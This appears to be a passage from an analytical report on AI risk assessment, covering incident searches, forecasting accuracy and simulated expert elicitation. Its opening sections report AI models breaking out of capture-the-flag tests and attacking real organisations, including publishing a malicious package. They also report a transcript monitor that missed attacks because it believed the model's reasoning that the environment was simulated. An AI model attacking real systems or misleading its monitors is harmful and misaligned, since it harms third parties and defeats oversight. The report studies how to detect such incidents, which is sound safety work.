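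### Anthropic's search for attacks on real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then looked for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents the next day.

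In each incident, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which means breaking into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organisations. In one case it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The three incidents involved six runs, about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

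The search had missed an incident. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an agentic search, in which a model typically decides where to look instead of reading every record. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. A scan of this set revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. The search seems to have missed this incident because it never collected the relevant records, so even a model that recognised every attack it read would not have caught it.

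The extra case dated from January, whereas Anthropic had said in July that the earliest incidents dated from April. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Before it became public, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress had written to the company, criticising it for failing to notice another incident for about three months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and logs from training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

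METR (2026) announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's experience is a good reason to treat the results of a first scan as provisional.

### What a clean sample can rule out

A common way to check a search is to read a random sample of the records it did not flag. The first scan of the 481 million transcripts left about 472 million unflagged. Suppose staff had read a random 3,000 of these and found no attacks on real systems.

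If a share *q* of the unflagged records are cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 records, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Across 472 million records, that allows up to about 472,000 missed cases. This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true number. The search found four incidents, so the sample cannot show whether the search found every incident or missed nearly all of them.

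A larger sample does not help much. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the search missed fewer than ten cases, staff would have to read well over 100 million records. To rule out even one missed case with the same confidence, they would have to read 95 per cent of the records they are sampling from. The calculation assumes that readers recognise every case they see. If they recognised only half, the upper limit on missed cases would double.

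The same formula applies to the contractor conversations. Staff read 30 red-teaming transcripts and found no clear misuse, so the upper bound is 3/30, or 10 per cent. About 38 of the 378 conversations could still have involved misuse. Reading the other 348 would have taken a modest amount of work and settled whether any did.

### Better checks

Random samples of unflagged records can't reliably measure a search's recall, the share of relevant cases it finds, when those samples contain almost no cases. An assessor can measure recall directly by having someone outside the search team add known cases to the records, without telling the team which they are, and count how many the search finds. If the search finds all of 300 planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind is at least 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a search with lower recall would find all 300 less than one time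 in twenty.

Finding the four known incidents again was a small test of this sort. A search with 47 per cent recall would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time, so the result rules out very poor recall but not mediocre recall. The test was also easy, since Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the search.

Planted cases can only represent dangers that somebody has thought of. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted systems. A set of planted cases written before July might well have left out that situation too.

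In stratified sampling, the assessor divides the unflagged records into groups and reads a larger share of the groups most likely to contain cases. Suppose 2 million of the 472 million unflagged transcripts came from cybersecurity tests. If staff read 3,000 of those and found nothing, the upper bound for that group would be about 2,000 missed cases, compared with 472,000 for a sample of the same size drawn from all the unflagged transcripts. The sample would provide no information about the other 470 million, so the assessor would need a separate reason to think them safe, such as proof that the machines used in those runs had no internet connection. The grouping can also be wrong. Anthropic's July review covered the runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the January incident was in a set of runs that the company had not identified.

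A second search helps most when it works differently from the first. Two searches with 80 per cent recall would together miss 4 per cent of cases if their errors were independent, but 20 per cent if they missed the same ones. Running the same model twice is likely to give a result closer to 20 per cent. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods that differ more, a standard keyword filter and a language model that assessed the articles, for finding clinical trials in PubMed, a medical database. If two such searches overlap, the capture-recapture calculation used for hazard lists can give a rough minimum for the number of cases both missed.

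A monitor can catch different incidents depending on whether it reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, in which a Claude model reads transcripts after the event, on the three incidents disclosed in July. With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the malicious package incident, because it treated as true the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. In another incident, the monitor flagged nothing without the reasoning but caught the attack with it, because the model's reasoning described the harm. Running both versions would have caught both incidents.

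Both versions still depend on the transcript. Rep. Casar's office had asked Anthropic for evidence from other sources, and the package incident shows why the request is reasonable. A network log records a connection to an outside system whether or not the model treats the system as real.

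## AI forecasts and what their track record shows about extreme events

An assessor who has a scenario and some evidence still needs a probability. Several companies now offer AI systems that will estimate one for almost any question within minutes, and people already ask them about global catastrophes. *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a livestream in which Hanania and Metaculus's director of product asked the site's new Autocast tool whether AI will kill 80 per cent of humanity by 2100. AI forecasters have a good track record, but nearly all of it comes from questions about things like petrol prices and elections, most of which resolve within months.

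### How a forecasting system works

Metaculus runs 65 simple forecasting bots, which mostly differ only in the language model they use. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, each bot starts with a question, some background and the exact rules for deciding the answer. It searches for recent news and passes a summary to the model with a prompt of about 30 lines. The model notes how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, describes one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, and then gives a probability. The bot repeats the forecast five times and submits the combined result.

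More elaborate systems divide the work into steps. A system from the company Cassi AI splits the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters out pages that are old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

Many developers also adjust that number. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, recommends a correction called Platt scaling, which on yes-or-no questions has the form

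adjusted odds = c × (original odds)ᵇ

The developer chooses *b* and *c* to make the system's past forecasts fit what happened. This correction brings a small but reliable gain on ordinary questions, but it can greatly change forecasts of rare events with little evidence to support the change. Suppose a system's forecasts have been too close to 50 per cent, and the developer sets *b* to 1.5 and *c* to 1. A forecast of 10 per cent becomes 3.6 per cent, and hundreds of resolved questions may support that change. A forecast of 0.1 per cent becomes about 0.003 per cent, some thirty times lower, although the past questions probably included almost no events that improbable.

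Other common adjustments also distort small probabilities. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 38 per cent of the winners capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum, because one overconfident mistake can erase a season's gains. A system with a minimum of 1 per cent will report 1 per cent for a one-in-a-million event. Taking the median of several runs can also hide a danger. If four runs give 0.1 per cent and a fifth gives 5 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent while the mean is about 1.1 per cent. The fifth estimate may rest on a made-up claim, or on a route to disaster that the other runs left out. An assessor should therefore ask for the separate runs and the unadjusted forecasts as well as the final number.

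### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is 0 and worse scores are more negative. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

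The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for events that a forecaster considers nearly impossible. If such an event happens, a forecast of 1 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.980, and a forecast of 0.1 per cent gets 0.998, which is hardly worse. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of zero would score minus infinity. The logarithmic score is therefore more informative about rare events, but tournaments sometimes reduce its penalties. Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst forecasts.

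### The record against human forecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about events that have not happened yet. Half the questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and software generates the other half from databases on topics such as share prices and armed conflicts. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017.

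By July 2026, AI systems were almost as accurate as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance alone could easily explain the remaining difference. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

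The humans in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services. However, the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, adds that the human scores rest on 57 market questions and 521 database questions, none of which the AI systems answered. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each group's questions were.

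Dominus also examined what the market questions measure. Forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. That price is already a good forecast, and for half of these questions it is within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, the Institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system 76.6, but after correcting for the number of entries, Dominus could not show that any of the 527 beat the price. Systems that do well by starting from a price are therefore seriously limited for assessors, because most catastrophic risks have no deep market to supply one.

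Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison. Ten of its Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records, answer the same questions as the bots, and the bots cannot see their answers. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using other questions and combines each group's forecasts. If the answer to a question is Yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A negative score means the Pros did better.

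| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant win for Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did. At the spring score of −1.25, the difference is about 1 per cent. The spring score comes from 99 shared questions and has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either group could have been somewhat better.

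The summer figures are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which also tested a team of all 274 bots. That team scored −12.08, far below the ten-bot team, so an assessor who uses an average bot can't rely on the record of the best ones. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

The Metaculus Cup is a more public contest, open to hundreds of people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, said he had spent less than 150 hours on it. It beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

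But one Cup is weak evidence. A blog post from earlier that summer, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, says it has about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. The humans who enter are also not necessarily the best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The Metaculus tournaments support the more modest conclusion that the best AI systems are now about as good as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

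### The trouble with backtests

To avoid waiting months for answers, developers often use backtests, in which a system answers old questions as if it did not know what happened. In an early example, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) gave a language model access to news and tested it on questions from forecasting sites. Its Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) combined 12 models and could not distinguish their accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people, but a test with only 31 questions could easily have missed a real difference. Both results are now outdated because the models are several generations old.

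Later backtests led to stronger claims. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system by Phan and colleagues that scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Before Platt scaling, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and nobody applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. The result also did not hold up in an informal test on different questions.

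A backtest can go wrong if the model's training data include news from after the question's date, because that news may contain the answer. Telling the model to ignore this information does not work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models told to act as if they lacked the information differed by 52 per cent from those of models that did lack it.

Web searches can also reveal the answer to the question being forecast. Search engines sometimes get a page's date wrong, and a website may add later news to an article that keeps its original date. The developers of the AIA Forecaster found leaks in 1.65 per cent of its search results. The system's Brier score was 0.108, which is 0.003 better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Leaks could have lowered its average score by about that much if they had given away the answers to just 3 per cent of the questions.

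The choice of questions causes subtler problems. Someone who writes test questions from old news may ask whether a particular bridge will collapse by March only because it did. If a developer collects questions from 2024 about whether something will happen by 2030 and keeps only those that already have an answer, nearly all the answers will be Yes, because a No usually can't be confirmed until 2030.

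In most question sets, more questions resolve No than Yes. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, and Metaculus prompts its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo. This is sound advice for ordinary questions, but when most answers are No, a low Brier score may reflect easy questions. If 95 per cent of the questions in a set resolve No, someone who answers 5 per cent every time will score 0.0475, which looks better than the superforecasters' 0.081 on ForecastBench. Live tournaments share this weakness, since a program that always predicts no catastrophe will have a perfect record until one happens.

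### From ordinary questions to rare ones

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent. For an extinction risk, that tenfold error could change a government's whole policy. The expected Brier penalty for it is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 per question

Forecasting 1 per cent when the true probability is 0.1 per cent adds only about 0.00008 to the expected Brier score. The October 2025 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was 0.020, about 250 times as large. A system could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event with almost no effect on its leaderboard score. The penalty is the same for forecasting 0.1 per cent when the true probability is 1 per cent, although underestimating an extinction risk is usually the worse mistake.

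A more sensitive test compares how well the two probabilities explain a series of outcomes. Each time the rare event fails to happen, the evidence shifts slightly towards 0.1 per cent, by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each time it does happen, the evidence shifts towards 1 per cent by a factor of ten. If 0.1 per cent is right, the average gain per question, measured in natural logarithms, is

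0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) ≈ 0.00674

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 against the forecaster requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. At 0.00674 per question, that takes about 445 independent questions in expectation.

The result of any one test would still depend heavily on luck. There is a 64 per cent chance that none of the 445 events happens, and the odds against the forecaster would then be about 56 to 1. If a single event happens, those odds fall to between 5 and 6 to 1. Rarer events require proportionally more questions, so distinguishing a probability of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent takes about 4,500.

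The figure of 445 is far below the hundred thousand forecasts needed to separate the two imaginary forecasters in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Those two agreed about every event likelier than 1 per cent, so most questions could not distinguish them, whereas every question here can. Even so, 445 is more than the 297 questions scored in Metaculus's spring tournament, few of which were about events this improbable.

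AI forecasters make a test of this size practical. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters costs over $10,000 and takes about a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An assessor could ask a system about thousands of rare but recurring events, such as a large earthquake near a given city next month or the failure of a given bank this year. The results would show whether the system can distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance, and would reveal hidden caps and extreme adjustments.

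But the questions have to be independent. If AI progress speeds up, nearly all of five hundred questions about AI could turn out the same way, and they would then provide little more information than a handful would. A system could also pass by looking up how often earthquakes and bank failures occur, which doesn't help with an event that has never happened. A good result would justify some confidence in the system's small probabilities where it has frequencies to draw on, but it wouldn't show whether the system correctly understands how humanity might die out.

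### Months and decades

Long time horizons raise a separate problem. The Cup covers four months, whereas a question about extinction by 2100 covers 74 years. People's forecasts become less accurate further into the future. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but humans made those forecasts.

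Small errors in a yearly risk estimate add up over decades. A constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 7 per cent by 2100, while 0.01 per cent a year comes to about 0.7 per cent. It takes thousands of independent forecasting questions to distinguish those two rates, even when the answers arrive quickly. The rate may also change over time, since a technology that barely exists today could account for most of the risk in 2060.

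Waiting for a longer record won't be enough to solve this, because developers replace their models every few months. Human forecasters also change over time, but less completely. If someone collects ten-year forecasts from a system today and scores them in 2036, the results will apply to a system that hardly anyone still uses. They could show whether a general method holds up over ten years, but newer systems would have different training data and probably different faults.

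### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on whether short-term forecasting skill helps with long-term risk comes from human forecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament, held from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

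The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that by 2100 a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by the same date. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The gap was even wider for extinction caused by AI.

One purpose of the tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to look for a link between near-term accuracy and long-term estimates. If either experts or superforecasters had been much better than the other group at near-term questions, that would have been a reason, though not a strong one, to prefer their long-term estimates. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*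 found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. The near-term records of experts and superforecasters therefore give no reason to prefer either the 6 per cent or the 1 per cent estimate.

Both groups also underestimated AI progress. More capable systems could do more harm, so this error is a good reason to revisit any low estimate of the danger from AI that depended on slow progress. It is much weaker evidence against an estimate that rested on confidence in human control, because someone who misjudged how fast AI would improve could still be right about whether people will keep control of it.

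Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the year ended. Some experts think the forecasters were unlucky, because AI capabilities rise together and many of the misses may therefore count as only one. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from a historical rate and adjusts it slightly, is at fault. If they are right, the problem is serious for AI forecasters, because their prompts and training may encourage that method.

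### Tests that need no outcome

An assessor can find some faults in AI forecasts before the outcome is known. The simplest check is for logical consistency, and it can be applied to extinction questions. For example, the probability of extinction by 2050 cannot exceed the probability by 2100. Extinction from AI cannot be more likely than extinction from any cause. The probabilities that humanity does and does not survive the century must add up to 100 per cent.

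The probabilities of extinction and survival should add up to 100 per cent. If a system gives extinction 3 per cent and survival 99 per cent, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. A trader could exploit the error by selling the system a ticket that pays £1 on extinction for 3p and another that pays £1 on survival for 99p. The trader would collect £1.02 and pay out at most £1, making a profit whatever happens. The assessor should ask the two questions in separate sessions, because a model that sees them together can make its answers consistent without having a stable estimate.

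Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence about a set of forecasts than failing one. Dividing the probability of every catastrophe in a consistent set by ten, and adding the remainder to the probability of no catastrophe, produces another consistent set. These checks can therefore expose confusion, but they cannot detect the tenfold error that matters most. The same limit applies to a model's estimates of quantities that nobody will measure.

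Conditional questions about early signs bring in some evidence from the world. Suppose a system gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 2 per cent. The assessor picks a sign that will be clear by 2030, such as an AI system evading its developer's control for a month. The system says that extinction would have a 10 per cent chance if the sign appears and 1 per cent if it does not. Those answers fit together only if the sign itself has a probability *s* of about 11 per cent:

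0.10 × s + 0.01 × (1 − s) = 0.02

The assessor can ask the system for *s* separately. An answer of 40 per cent would contradict its other answers. An answer of 11 per cent would be consistent with them, and the assessor can score it in 2030, along with forecasts of many other signs. A system that repeatedly gives high probabilities to warning signs that don't appear, or low probabilities to ones that do, predicts poorly how a disaster would develop. But this method doesn't test the 10 per cent and 1 per cent figures, and it can't help with disasters that have no warning signs.

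Current AI systems may also be bad at conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved since but still trail top superforecasters. They also doubt the popular shortcut of telling a model to assume fast AI progress, because the model tends to raise every AI-related estimate without working out what would follow.

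Even a correct conditional forecast does not show what causes what. A warning sign may accompany higher risk only because careless developers cause both. If so, preventing the sign would not make anyone safer. To study this problem, the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. This lets them find the true effect of each change, which they can never do in the real world. It is unknown whether skill at the game carries over to real policy.

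Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to score them against. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for the long run are hard to find. In reciprocal scoring, an organiser splits forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more for coming closer. If people expect the other group to think carefully about the question, their best strategy is to do the same.

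This discourages careless answers and unusual ones that the forecaster can't expect others to share. It can't detect an error that both groups make. If everyone believes that a risk is 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, they all get a perfect score, and a lone forecaster who knows the truth gains nothing by reporting it.

The method is even weaker with language models. Two copies of the same model can predict each other's forecasts almost perfectly because they are identical. Asking a model to predict a human panel's forecasts avoids that problem, but those forecasts must not be in the model's training data. A model asked for the superforecasters' median on extinction from AI may reproduce the 0.38 per cent figure from the published results of the 2022 tournament.

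## Language models as simulated experts in risk models

Most of the numbers in a risk model, unlike election forecasts, are never checked against a known result. Assessors usually ask human specialists for these numbers, but some researchers now use simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as an expert with a given background.

### Questioning human experts

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts give estimates over several rounds, with anonymous summaries between rounds. As Lorenz and Fritz describe it, all the experts start from the same briefing, a facilitator writes the summaries and includes the outliers' reasons, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

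In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts talk to one another between two rounds of private estimates. According to Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, they do this to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and they do not have to agree. The organiser combines their second-round answers mathematically. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. This four-part question is meant to reduce overconfidence.

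A simple average gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's classical model (1991) weights experts by their results on a test. The organiser asks each expert "seed questions" from their own field, whose answers the organiser knows but the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about 1 true answer fall below the lowest value, 9 between the lowest and the middle, 9 between the middle and the highest, and 1 above the highest.

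The organiser measures how far the actual shares *s* depart from the expected shares *p*, which are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, over *N* questions:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. An expert scores about 0.83 if the true answers to 20 questions fall 2, 8, 9 and 1 across the four intervals. An overconfident expert with 5 in each interval scores about 0.0001, because half the true answers lie outside a range that should hold 90 per cent of them. The organiser multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores usually differ much less between experts than calibration scores do, so the overconfident expert has almost no influence on the result.

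Eliciting estimates from experts is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. For NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 risk assessment of five nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. Few assessors could afford a study of that size, and an assessment of AI might be out of date before the experts had finished.

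### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed attempt to use simulated experts in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario has four kinds of risk factor:

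yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, each conditional on the one before. The researchers first used historical data to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, and had a specialist review each scenario. They then needed the uplift, the increase in a factor due to AI access.

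Two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, tie uplift to measurable performance. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For each factor, an expert imagines an AI system that can reliably solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones, but fails at most harder ones. The expert then estimates the factor's value if attackers had that system. Repeating this for five tasks of rising difficulty gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to risk.

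A Bayesian network combines the factors, each of which depends on the benchmark result. Once the analyst sets that result, a computer draws a random value for each factor from an expert's stated range and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of yearly losses. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, which preserves any tendency that expert has to be pessimistic across factors.

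A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about this work, guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if someone described the AI system to them and asked directly for the yearly risk, instead of asking many small questions. Krys, a SaferAI researcher, replied that the detailed questions work better in the group's experience, but he treated whether the small estimates can be reliably combined into a total as a separate question. Neither side had compared the two approaches on a question with a known answer.

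The detailed approach needs many estimates. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to estimate 50 values, one for each combination of the scenario's ten factors and five benchmark tasks, and then revisit them in a second round. According to the methodology paper, one risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work.

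For the rest, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas, written descriptions of imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. The prompt asks the model to work out what an AI system that solved the benchmark task could do, then propose a range. It then asks the model to check the range for overconfidence or underconfidence, consider what the numbers would imply in practice, and give a final estimate. Early trials of a second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so the researchers used only one round. A human specialist checked all the simulated values for implausible ones.

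### Simulated and human experts compared

The ransomware scenario is the only one with both kinds of estimate. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human experts', by as much as 70 per cent.

Differences between the simulated and human experts' estimates of quantities compound because the risk model multiplies those quantities. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each half the human figure, their total would be one-eighth as large, even if the two groups agreed on every probability. In the actual comparison, the human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. Close agreement on most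 of the inputs is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the total.

The lower figures may be right. In their written reasons, the simulated experts sensibly doubted that success at capture-the-flag exercises would carry over to real attacks. The human estimates also had clear faults. One expert apparently ignored the no-AI baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for all five benchmark tasks.

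But the simulated estimates had a more systematic fault in that risk did not always rise with capability. For some factors, the estimated uplift was lower for an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the prompt stated that it could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the harder task may have seemed less relevant to the attack, or that they had ranked the tasks' difficulty incorrectly. The human experts saw all five tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates.

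In two of the other scenarios, the simulated estimates implied that the AI systems of late 2025 *reduced* the expected harm. The written reasons partly explain this, since they mention AI tools that mislead their users or slow them down. The rest comes from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. SaferAI's models calculate the mean of a quantity as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

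Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. A simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 5 to 20. The mean falls to about 12.2, so the expected harm nearly halves even though the expert thought AI would make things worse. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in their results: the simulated experts replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, more symmetrical ones.

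They do not recommend using their exact numbers for decisions, and the comparison supports that advice. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of uplift to compare with the simulated ones.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi is a more complete imitation of a human panel, because a language model also plays the facilitator. In each round *r*, simulated expert *j* produces an estimate

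q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)

Here *M* is the language model, *Q* is the quantity, *E* is the evidence in the briefing, πⱼ is the persona, and *F* is the anonymous summary of the previous round, which is empty in round one. After the last round, the analyst takes the mean or median of the panel.

Everything that affects a simulated panel's estimate is written down, so an analyst can change one part and run the panel again. Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's nine-expert study with GPT-5.1 for about $11 in under 11 minutes. At that price, an assessor can remove a piece of evidence to see whether the estimate changes, which hardly anyone could afford to do with human experts.

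Since nobody knows the true values of the quantities in a risk model, Lorenz and Fritz look for reasons to reject the method. They say any reliable estimator must be accurate and calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates must respond properly when evidence is added or removed. They also compare the method's answers with those of human panels and read the reasons it gives, but treat both only as supporting evidence.

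### Tests with known answers

The questions with known answers were based on the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. For each score in turn, the panel saw the other scores with a description of each agent and was asked for the missing one. This is called leave-one-out testing.

The two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, estimated the scores accurately. The correlation *r* between estimated and actual scores, which is 1 when they lie exactly on a rising straight line, was between 0.91 and 0.98. A panel that halved every score would also have a correlation of 1, so the size of the errors matters too. The average error was small, between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the other scores. Two of the three open-weight models did about as well. The third, Llama 4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74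 on Cybench.

The highest correlations, 0.95 and 0.97, make the method look somewhat better than it is. BountyBench has three types of task, and agents fix flaws far more often than they find them. Predictions based only on the average score for each type would already reach a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the correlation was only 0.71.

The models could also have memorized the scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without showing any others, the errors were about three to four times as large, so memorization alone does not explain the results. For agents whose scores came out after each model's training data ended, the errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, but chance could explain the increase.

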